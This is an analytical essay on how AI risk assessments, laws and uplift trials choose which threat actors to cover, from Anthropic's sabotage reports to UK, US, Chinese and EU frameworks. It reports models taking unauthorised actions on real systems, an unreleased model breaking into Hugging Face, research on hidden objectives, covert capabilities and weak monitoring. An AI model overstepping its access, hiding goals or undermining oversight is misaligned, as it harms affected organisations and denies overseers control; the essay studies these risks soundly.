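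Governments and rival developers appear in Anthropic's assessment as victims rather than threat actors. The pathway about governments covers what a model might do to a government on its own initiative, not what a government might do with an obedient model. The February report also covers Claude Gov, a version for government customers, and a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. Under the sabotage threat model, Anthropic assessed whether both models were themselves aligned. That threat model doesn't cover what users might ask them to do.

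Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written in April for the Claude Mythos Preview model, left out both outside pathways. The company reasoned that so few customers had access to the model that the risk from external use was low enough to exclude them. This argument is weaker for pathways that run through a few powerful organisations than it would be for the general public, since a single government department or rival laboratory among the customers might be enough to create the risk. Anthropic restored both pathways in August.

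The treatment of mistakes also changed. The February sabotage threat model included innocent errors by a model doing important work. The April update excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse by people, and the August edition also excludes honest mistakes. Leaving them out keeps the definition tidy, because an accident has no actor, but someone still has to assess accidents. thezvi argues that the failures at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in were mostly incidental harm, including damage to the company's training process, and that an assessment limited to hostile aims would miss much of what went wrong.

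### A person and a model working together

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has the clearest exclusion in the series. It covers only harm caused largely by the model's own actions and leaves out threats where "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". Separating the two makes sense because evidence that a model has no dangerous goals doesn't show what goals the staff have, and an analysis of both at once would be hard to follow. The exclusion would matter little if another assessment covered threats from people.

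The sabotage report excludes cases in which human intent is central, and the other assessments cover only some of those cases. Anthropic's misuse threat models are about chemical and biological weapons, so a person who uses a model for some other harmful purpose can be left out of both. For example, a manager might have an obedient model rewrite safety results to get a release approved, or an employee might have it prepare training data that will make its successor favour one political party. Human intent is central in both cases and neither involves a weapon, so they are outside the scope of both the sabotage report and the misuse assessments.

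A human and a model may also be more dangerous together than either is alone, so showing that each is harmless alone does not show that the pair is harmless. As part of its case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model's limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards. But a human partner could supply the plan, and the model could do work for which the human would otherwise have to recruit people, who might object or talk.

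Monitoring of internal use could also address the threat from employees, because logs record harmful work regardless of who requested it. It is less convincing as a safeguard against leaders, who may control the monitoring. The most capable model in the August report, which Anthropic calls Model 2, was for internal use only, so the company's own staff had a somewhat stronger system than any customer. Anthropic assessed what Model 2 might do on its own, but devoted no threat model to who could direct it and for what purpose.

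### Deliberately engineered misalignment

The August report fills part of this gap. Anthropic now divides the risk from misaligned models into three terms:

Misalignment risk = R(covered) + R(other) + R(engineered)

R(covered) is harm that follows one of the eight pathways and comes from natural misalignment, meaning misalignment that nobody intended. R(other) is harm that natural misalignment causes in any other way. R(engineered) is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system creates on purpose, for instance by poisoning training data. All three count only catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards.

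The covered term has a further breakdown. It distinguishes misalignment that the company already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is:

Probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic mostly describes risk in words such as "low" and "very low" rather than numbers. It supports these ratings with a chain of claims. The most important is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is wrong, many of the others fail too, because they rely on the absence of warning signs as evidence of safety.

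The arguments about the covered risk run from page 27 to page 63, while Claim 8, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, is confined to page 65. The total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so, as thezvi points out, a "low" for engineered misalignment makes the total at least "low". But Anthropic believed that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

The company reached "low" for a different reason. In April it had called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. By August it had learned of the incidents described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it raised the rating as a precaution.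 On the ordinary meaning of the words, thezvi is right, and the higher rating was due even without the incidents. However, the labels have no strict definitions, so "low" in Claim 8 may not mean exactly what it means for the total.

Anthropic gives two reasons for Claim 8. The first is that sabotage would be difficult, because a saboteur would have to give a model a capable hidden flaw and get it past the company's checks. The second is that people mostly act from self-interest, and few would want to engineer a flaw that causes a catastrophe.

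The difficulty argument has some experimental support. Anthropic's researchers have tried to train misaligned models on purpose, and small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. Some of the models behaved badly only in certain settings, and models trained to lie about a topic tended to admit it when pressed. In one study, the researchers needed heavy-handed methods to instil a hidden objective and then intensive further training to stop the model from confessing it. However, these experiments mostly used much weaker models than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said in April that this significantly limited its confidence that the findings would apply to that model. Anthropic also conceded, in both the Opus 4.6 report and the April update, that it could not definitively rule out deliberate corruption of training.

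The motive argument is weaker. thezvi objects that it confuses intending to plant a flaw with intending the worst that could follow from it. A foreign intelligence service might want a model that quietly passes on its users' secrets, and an employee might want one that favours a particular company. Either flaw could do far more damage than its maker intended once the model was helping to write code for governments or train its own successors.

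A self-interested person could also intend a catastrophe. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which somebody who expects to end up in charge might welcome. The company accepts this elsewhere, since the regime with a runaway lead in AI, one of its examples, gains from other people's disaster. Its weapons threat models even include people willing to kill on a huge scale with no obvious benefit to themselves. Anthropic could answer that millions of people use its products while very few can alter a model's training, so a murderous outsider is much more likely than a murderous insider. That is a reasonable argument about how many people have the opportunity, but it doesn't show that insiders lack the motive.

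The strongest actors also have the most opportunity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* includes a security appendix that covers protection against criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. It still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers, and Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop them. The appendix is about stolen weights rather than corrupted training, but a state that can place an agent in the company or break in undetected presumably has a better chance of tampering with training than anyone else. It also has more to gain from secret influence over a widely used model. The motive premise is reasonably plausible for a lone employee, who would have to want a catastrophe for its own sake, but for states and people seeking power, Claim 8 depends almost entirely on how difficult the tampering is.

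Even if Claim 8 were convincing, it would leave out harm from models that work as intended. Anthropic counts a model's internal reasoning as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who understood the whole situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. A model that knowingly helped with a coup would qualify. But a model that matches faces in photographs may have no information that a government will use the matches to arrest its opponents, and its reasoning need not be objectionable. None of the three terms includes that harm, however large it is.

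### METR's reviews

METR has published outside reviews of several of these assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a version from March, found the evidence about Opus 4.6 generally clear but called for more analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that the February chapter did not adequately support Anthropic's "very low" rating of the risk from automated research.

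In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August misalignment chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

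A review on those terms can test Anthropic's reasoning, but reviewers who see only the company's own account can hardly find out what it omits. METR's reviews also follow Anthropic's reports chapter by chapter, so reviewers have little occasion to ask about an actor that has no chapter.

METR had much greater access for its next review, which covered the August chapter on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

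That finding also affects human actors, because Anthropic had planned to have its logs of internal development in place by the time its models reached the threshold. thezvi judged that the company was still not close to completing all the measures planned for that point. If METR's suspicion is correct, the models may have reached the threshold before the controls on the people who direct them were ready.

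## National risk assessments and AI laws

None of the three company frameworks compared in detail above treats the developer's own government as a possible source of harm. National risk assessments, in which governments rank the dangers their countries face, are a natural place to look for what companies leave out, because governments have intelligence agencies and legal powers that no company can match. But like companies, governments have difficulty assessing themselves as threats. AI laws also determine which harms companies must assess and which they may ignore.

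### How the UK register rates a threat

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on July 14. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and its readers are mainly emergency planners and businesses. It contains 95 risks, from heatwaves to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

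The register divides risks into non-malicious and malicious. Non-malicious risks are accidents and natural hazards. Malicious risks come from what the previous edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), calls "malign actors who seek to do us harm".

Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious and non-malicious risks differently. For a non-malicious risk, the responsible department uses data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance of the event over five years. For a malicious risk, assessors weigh an actor's intent to attack, its capability and the vulnerability of its targets, and combine them into one percentage. They look only two years ahead because malicious threats can change much faster. Departments also score the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and security, and combine the scores into one for overall impact.

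| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A risk can score high on one scale and low on the other. The two time periods also make risks harder to compare. If a cyberattack and a flood each have a 15% chance of happening within their respective periods, both get a likelihood score of 4, even though the attack's chance is about 8% a year and the flood's is about 3%.

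Each pair of scores applies to a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk once assessors have discounted highly unlikely variations. The scenario is a basis for planning, not a forecast. For a pandemic, planners assume that half the population falls ill, although the real share could be higher or lower.

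The register can include very unlikely risks, since its lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%. Every risk has an owner, usually a department, which assesses its likelihood and impact. The government consults academics and industry when it chooses the risks, so an outsider could propose a scenario in which ministers misuse AI, but some part of the government would still have to own that scenario and assess it.

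The government can reasonably defend gaps in the list because it aims to include only a representative range of risks, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A hospital needs a generator whether a storm, a foreign state or an AI system cut off the power. This defence works well for emergency response but less well for prevention, which depends on who might act. It also does little to justify leaving out harms that never become an emergency, such as a government's slowly growing ability to watch its critics.

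The public register also deliberately omits some highly sensitive risks, so an actor missing from it may still be in the classified version.

### A cyberattack on a data centre

One of the new entries for 2026 shows how AI affects the scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "disruptive and sophisticated" attack on one or more colocation data centres, buildings where many organisations keep their servers. The attackers steal customer information, intellectual property or operational details. Disaster recovery takes several days to several weeks, and restoring the lost information could take years.

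The two-year period applies because the risk is malicious. AI mainly changes the attackers' capability. The UK Government notes that AI can automate the launch of cyberattacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lowers the barrier to entry. In the formula for added risk, that could raise the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance that each attempt succeeds. The attack's assessed likelihood is 5% to 25%, and its impact is "moderate", which corresponds to as many as 200 deaths or a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

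The published score doesn't show how much of the danger comes from AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that cyberattacks on water systems and on the police have the same scores. This is probably because the government groups its most sensitive risks and publishes one average position for each group, as it did in 2025. Grouping protects secrets, but a sharp rise in the danger to data centres alone might not move the average. The likelihood bands are also so wide that a rise from 6% to 24% would leave the score at 4.

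The scenario assumes a human attacker who may have AI tools. An AI system that broke into a data centre on its own initiative, as OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, would be harder to classify. Officials might treat an attack that nobody intended as an accident and estimate its likelihood from past failures, even though such a system can adapt as human attackers do. To treat it as malicious, they would have to judge the system's intent.

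### AI, companies and the state in British assessments

The register has no separate entry for AI because the UK classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government covers chronic risks in another document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It describes 26 of them without scoring their likelihood or impact, because officials consider such scores less effective for systemic, lasting problems. For each risk, it sets out the evidence, examples of countermeasures and possible futures.

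The AI entry is mostly about people who misuse the technology. It discusses fraud, child abuse material, disinformation, data poisoning and cyberattacks, and warns that open-source models could help less sophisticated attackers. It also covers biased decisions and lost jobs. It mentions that AI may advance faster than safety measures but has no scenario in which a system escapes human control.

In February 2026 a Cabinet Office minister was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. Loss of control is not among the new risks listed in the official guide to the July edition. British officials have therefore considered misaligned AI, but they have not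 given users of the public register a scenario to plan for. The chronic label suits gradual changes, such as job losses, better than an AI system that could cause an emergency within hours. At every update, departments must at least show how chronic risks such as AI make acute ones worse.

The Chronic Risks Analysis does treat technology companies as a source of danger. It has an entry on the dominance of a few global firms, two of which control 70% to 90% of the UK cloud computing market. The entry warns that such companies could threaten to relocate unless governments grant low taxes and lighter regulation, "potentially weakening governmental control". It adds that frontier AI further concentrates their power.

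By the standard used for company frameworks, this actor is covered, because the entry lists competition law and an investigation by the competition regulator as countermeasures. Those measures address market power but would do little about a chief executive who used the company's best models to seize political power, which the entry does not discuss. The first countermeasure listed is the government's industrial strategy, whose aims include creating the UK's first trillion-dollar technology business by 2035. A government that wants larger technology companies may be reluctant to describe their leaders as a threat.

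The list of dangers leaves out the British state partly because state threats are defined as "actions by foreign governments" that go beyond normal diplomacy but fall short of armed conflict. The analysis warns that state-linked actors could use AI to develop new surveillance technologies, but the definition would not cover the Home Office doing the same.

The new register comes closest to including domestic politicians in its entry on interference in democracy. Defence Online (2026) links the update to growing interference by hostile states and by non-state groups. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a list of dangers that includes attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of voters and leaks of hacked information, along with "any element of foreign interference in any of these". The scenario therefore does not require foreign involvement. A British party that used AI to intimidate voters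 would fit it, even if that party was in government, but the quoted text does not mention governing parties.

The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, organises its work by ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers "domains critical to national security and public safety". The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The AI is the actor in the area of autonomous behaviour, while the other areas mostly concern what people could do with it.

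None of those areas is specific to governments or company leaders, though tests of influence would be relevant to both. The institute is part of the science department. Narayan (2026), a minister there, says in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute works with the national security community as well as with companies. It depends on both for information and access, which helps it find out what a terrorist could do with a model but makes it hard to publish a study of what its partners could do.

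### The US intelligence community's annual assessment

The US intelligence agencies present an Annual Threat Assessment to Congress. When Director of National Intelligence Gabbard introduced the latest edition in March, she told senators that it followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*), so the White House had a large say in the order of topics. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists drug cartels, migration and terrorism from the Middle East among the top concerns at home. AI comes under technological challenges, beside quantum computing.

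When Gabbard discussed AI, she spoke mostly about foreign states and criminals. She called China the most capable competitor in AI and expected the technology to accelerate hacking by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups. Her main example was an operation in August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool to extort money from governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says China ran that operation, but Gabbard's prepared statement, as delivered, attributes it only to "cyber actors".

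In her statement to the Senate, intelligence chief Gabbard devoted half a sentence to misaligned AI. She wanted humans to stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Her statement does not estimate the danger or include any measure against it.

Gabbard's statement does not list American companies or the US government as sources of danger. She described the subject as threats to "US citizens, our homeland, and our interests", which doesn't exclude threats from Washington, so she leaves them out without saying so. There is still a good reason to omit them. Intelligence agencies that wrote threat assessments of domestic politicians or companies could easily become political weapons, and US law restricts what they may do at home.

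Other changes are harder to justify. In 2024 the assessment warned that authoritarian regimes might use AI to watch and coerce their own populations, and that governments would probably use it for repression abroad. According to Defense One, the 2026 report and hearing contained no meaningful mention of AI's role in disinformation, election interference or the spread of autocracy. Over the previous two years, the administration and its party had dismantled much of the work against misinformation, including an office at the State Department.

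The danger does not seem to have disappeared. The European Union's foreign policy chief was still warning about AI and "cognitive warfare" that same week, and Britain added interference in democracy to its register four months later. Politics is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the American change. The agencies may have had other reasons for shortening the list, and the classified assessments may still cover the subject.

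### The White House plan, China's framework and the international report

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is a strategy for AI leadership that includes some risk assessment. It predicts that the most powerful models will pose new dangers in cyberattack and weapons development, and it calls for testing Chinese models and working with developers to counter malicious hackers and insider threats. It also proposes research on how to interpret and control AI systems, though largely because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence.

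The plan does treat American developers as a possible source of harm, in that federal agencies are to buy models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". That wording would cover a company that secretly trained its model to favour the politics of the company's leaders. But the government would decide what counts as bias, and the plan has no equivalent test for a government that asks a developer to favour the government's views.

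China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* appeared in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It covers criminal misuse, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The first edition, from 2024, described misaligned AI more bluntly than most Western government documents, including a risk that AI would acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from humans.

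That edition also accused certain countries of using export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain. The American and Chinese documents therefore each present the other country as a danger and their own government as the protector. Chinese developers have many safety duties, mainly to prevent accidents and misuse by others. The framework's risk categories do not include state surveillance of Chinese citizens.

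An international assessment has no single home government, so it could in principle discuss every government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the support of more than 30 nations, and its main concerns include deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society. The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 edition's section on market concentration after the writers narrowed the scope to emerging risks. Neither edition has a separate category for governments that use AI against their own people. This may be because governments back the report, although its expert writers have editorial independence.

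The table covers only the actors that each document links to AI. The row for the US threat assessment is based on Gabbard's statement and the press reports above.

| Document | Foreign states | Terrorists and criminals | Insiders and company leaders | Home government | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | Covered | Covered | No AI entry | No AI entry | Left to another register |
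| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | Covered | Covered | Firms covered for market power | Outside the definition of state threats | No scenario |
| UK Frontier AI Trends Report | Implied by tests | Implied by tests | No test area | No test area | Covered |
| US Annual Threat Assessment | Covered | Covered | Silent omission | Silent omission | Named without a safeguard |
| US AI Action Plan | Covered | Covered | Insiders, and biased developers | Silent omission | Covered by research |
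| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Covered | Covered | Duties for developers, no category for hostile leaders | Silent omission | Covered |
| International AI Safety Report | Covered under misuse | Covered | No separate category | No separate category | Covered |

### What California and New York make companies assess

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models that only their own staff use.

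The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
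- evade the control of its developer or user

The first item can apply to anyone who wants a weapon, and the other two are about the AI system. None of the three covers a person who closely supervises a model during a cyberattack. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step in an attack that shut down hospitals and killed 60 people, the deaths would pass the threshold but the conduct would not meet the definition. For the same reason, the definition would not cover a company leader who used obedient models to take over a government.

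SB 53 also explicitly excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Two sensible reasons for this are that a state has little constitutional power to regulate federal operations, and that federal laboratories lawfully work on nuclear weapons and on defences against biological ones. The exclusion is also limited to lawful activity, so it does not cover everything that federal officials do. Even without the exclusion, the definition would not cover mass surveillance or political repression, because neither is on its list of conduct.

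The law does more about company leaders in its whistleblower rules. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses, an exception that Meta's complaints channel lacks.

New York's RAISE Act began with a similar list. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws give companies a legal reason to study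 terrorists and misaligned AI, but little reason to study powerful people who direct an AI to cause harm.

### The EU's exclusion and its code of practice

The EU AI Act has a broader exclusion than California's. The Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This holds whether a public body or a private contractor does the work, and even if the activity is unlawful. According to the Act's preamble, this is because national security is the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and because international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

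The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a system that an army develops comes under the Act if a police force later uses it for ordinary law enforcement. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to both a defence ministry and the public still has its own duties under the Act, although the ministry's military use remains excluded.

In other areas, the Act treats European governments as a source of danger more directly than any of the national assessments do. It bans social scoring, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places, and forbids using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. These rules show that lawmakers can identify their own authorities as potential abusers and set safeguards against them. They also make the definition of national security more important, because an agency that can classify its surveillance as national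 security avoids the rules.

For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The cyber category would include the gang in the hospital example because, unlike California's definition, it applies even when there is human oversight. Harmful manipulation covers efforts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers. A governing party or a developer's own leaders could do this as easily as a foreign intelligence service. Signatories must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and they must include insiders.

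The code also directs developers to look for other systemic risks and gives concentration of power as an example. A developer could use that passage to study a coup by its own executives. But the developer must first decide that the risk is relevant to its model, and the people deciding may be the ones the study would examine.

### Proposals in the US Congress

A federal law could widen these definitions or replace them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model. Its list of dangers includes loss of control, scheming by AI systems and the use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, which is not on California's list.

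That item could bring the US government into an American company's assessment, because governments are among the actors most able to erode civil liberties. But the bill doesn't make this explicit, and a department under the president's authority would run the tests. Officials would probably find it easier to ask how a company's product might harm privacy than how another department might use it.

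The White House wants Congress to override state AI rules that conflict with federal policy, and a presidential order of December 2025 told advisers to draft a law that would do so. If such a law cancelled the safety duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, American companies would face less legal pressure over which threat actors they assess. If it copied California's definition, it would extend the same gaps to the whole country.

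### The case for exempting governments

The best argument for these exemptions is that other rules already bind governments. Constitutions, courts, legislatures and the laws of war constrain a ministry whether or not it uses AI. Specialised rules also apply. The US Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the defence secretary new instructions. In Britain, independent judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants.

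Companies are also poor judges of their governments. They cannot see classified operations, and voters did not elect them to decide which public policies are dangerous. A developer that could withhold a model from the armed forces based on its own risk assessment would have considerable political power, a danger that a good assessment should itself consider.

Oversight of government may be weakest when people most need it, because a government that intends to abuse AI has a reason to weaken its overseers first and often has the means. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from the inside. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Rules that the executive writes for itself are even weaker, since a president can replace one memorandum with another.

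Exemptions for lawful activity also depend on someone being able to tell at the time what is lawful. From 2006, a secret US court authorised the National Security Agency to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it soon afterwards. Oversight eventually worked, but it took nine years and a leak by a contractor, Edward Snowden. A company that assessed the programme in 2010 under a definition like California's would have had good reason to leave it out.

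The two arguments support different parts of an exemption. The first is strong for military operations, which a company cannot see and should not control. It is weaker for the company's own conduct, such as which versions of a model it builds for officials, who approves them, and how its staff should respond to an order its lawyers consider illegal. A developer can assess all of that without judging government policy, and it could give the sensitive parts to a legislative committee instead of publishing them.

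## Capability tests and uplift trials

Unlike a law or a company policy, an experiment cannot leave the attacker vague. Researchers have to recruit particular people, give them a fixed number of hours and a set of tools, and decide how many failed attempts to allow. Those choices define an attacker, even if nobody wrote down a description. In the formula for added risk, such experiments help estimate Δp, the rise in the chance of success due to AI, and the estimate applies only to actors who resemble the one in the experiment.

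The version of the model tested also matters, because different threat actors can get access to different versions. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, covers several variants of one OpenAI model. The variants with full safeguards show what an ordinary customer could get, while the one with no biological safeguards is closer to what a thief or a privileged employee would have. SecureBio found that an early variant with its outer filters switched off rarely refused to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied an update that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards refused these requests throughout, so testing only those variants would have missed the problem.

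### Automated tests, red-teaming and uplift trials

Zhang describes three main methods of testing for misuse. Each can stand for a different actor.

| Method | Design | Actor it can stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | The model answers questions or completes tasks alone | An AI system working alone, or a person who follows its output and adds nothing |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists play the attacker and probe the model | A skilled person or small team with similar knowledge and resources |
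| Uplift trial | One group works with the model and another without it | People like the participants, for as long as the trial lasts |

Automated tests are easy to repeat and can cover many tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology with programming, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. A real laboratory robot also assembled DNA correctly using one model's scripts. Such results are a poor guide to what a beginner could do with AI, because a beginner may ask the wrong question or distrust a right answer.

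Red-teaming involves people but often has no comparison group, so the specialists doing it have to judge for themselves what the model added. The results also depend on their expertise. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, users with more scientific expertise got more out of it. Tests with a panel of experienced chemists therefore can't show how much a model would help a lone amateur.

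### How many attempts count

Suppose a model completes a task 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 100 | 99% |

Evaluators call the second and fourth rows pass@5 and pass@100. If a company treats a 50% chance of success as dangerous, it would judge this model safe against an attacker who gives up after five tries but dangerous with one who makes fourteen. Its judgment of the same model therefore depends on how patient it assumes the attacker is.

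The scoring rule can have the same effect. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 eight attempts at designing RNA sequences and compared its average score with the scores of 57 people who had done the task. The average beat three-quarters of them, and one of the eight attempts beat the best human score. An attacker who could test all eight designs would keep the best one and ignore the average.

Repeated attempts help with some attacks more than others. A hacker usually knows at once whether a stolen password works, so a hundred tries may take almost no effort. Somebody with a flawed plan for growing a pathogen may not discover the flaw for weeks, and each failure uses up materials and risks attracting attention. Attempts also may not be independent. A model can have a 5% success rate because it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts at the other nineteen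 would achieve nothing.

### Novice or expert in cyber thresholds

Companies' thresholds often don't specify how much patience or skill an evaluator should assume an attacker has. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues argued in January 2026 that companies' cyber thresholds typically lack grounding in specific threat models. Their comparison of the wording supports this. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, whether the user is a novice or an expert. Google DeepMind's requires enough help with cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm, but doesn't specify who receives the help. Google DeepMind's framework mentions well-resourced states elsewhere, but not in that threshold.

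Microsoft specifies the types of attacker it considers, but its Critical level covers two very different ones. A model can reach that level by enabling either a low-skilled person to exploit major vulnerabilities or a well-resourced expert to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

The choice of participants can determine the result of an uplift trial. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of breaking into a company from 1% to 20%, and an expert's from 60% to 65%. An evaluator who recruits students would correctly report a twentyfold increase, while one who recruits professionals would correctly report a small improvement. If the model instead found obscure flaws that only a professional can exploit, the professionals would show the larger gain.

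Jackson and colleagues add that an attack's complexity is no longer a good indicator of the attacker's skill, because AI can supply expertise on demand. They propose Bayesian networks, which break a scenario into linked variables, give each a probability and update the result as evidence arrives. An assessor could make the attacker's skill one of those variables and see how much the conclusion depends on it.

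### Novices at a computer

Researchers running biological uplift trials have been more explicit about their participants, though most of the trials have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such trials, including studies with 30, 10 and 8 people. In trials of that size, only a very large effect is likely to be distinguishable from chance.

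Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers came from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, and the lead author is not the Zhang who proposed the six-attribute profile. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 to work with or without AI, usually on a single coding or design task.

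The eight sets of tasks covered subjects including virology, molecular biology and the design of DNA fragments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and check one against another. The control group had web search with AI summaries disabled.

People with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, scoring just over 17% compared with about 5%. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and experts with only the internet 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the results may overstate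 the novices' advantage.

The one exception was a long virology design task, on which the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of what AI would have contributed. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others. If their explanation is right, AI helps least when the actor already has the right source.

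Several controls guarded against cheating. The platform logged every use of a model, and most people on the written tasks were hourly staff who got no bonus for correct answers. But participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their effort, and a few found some of the public test questions online. Some participants had experience writing prompts or testing models, so these biology novices were not necessarily new to AI.

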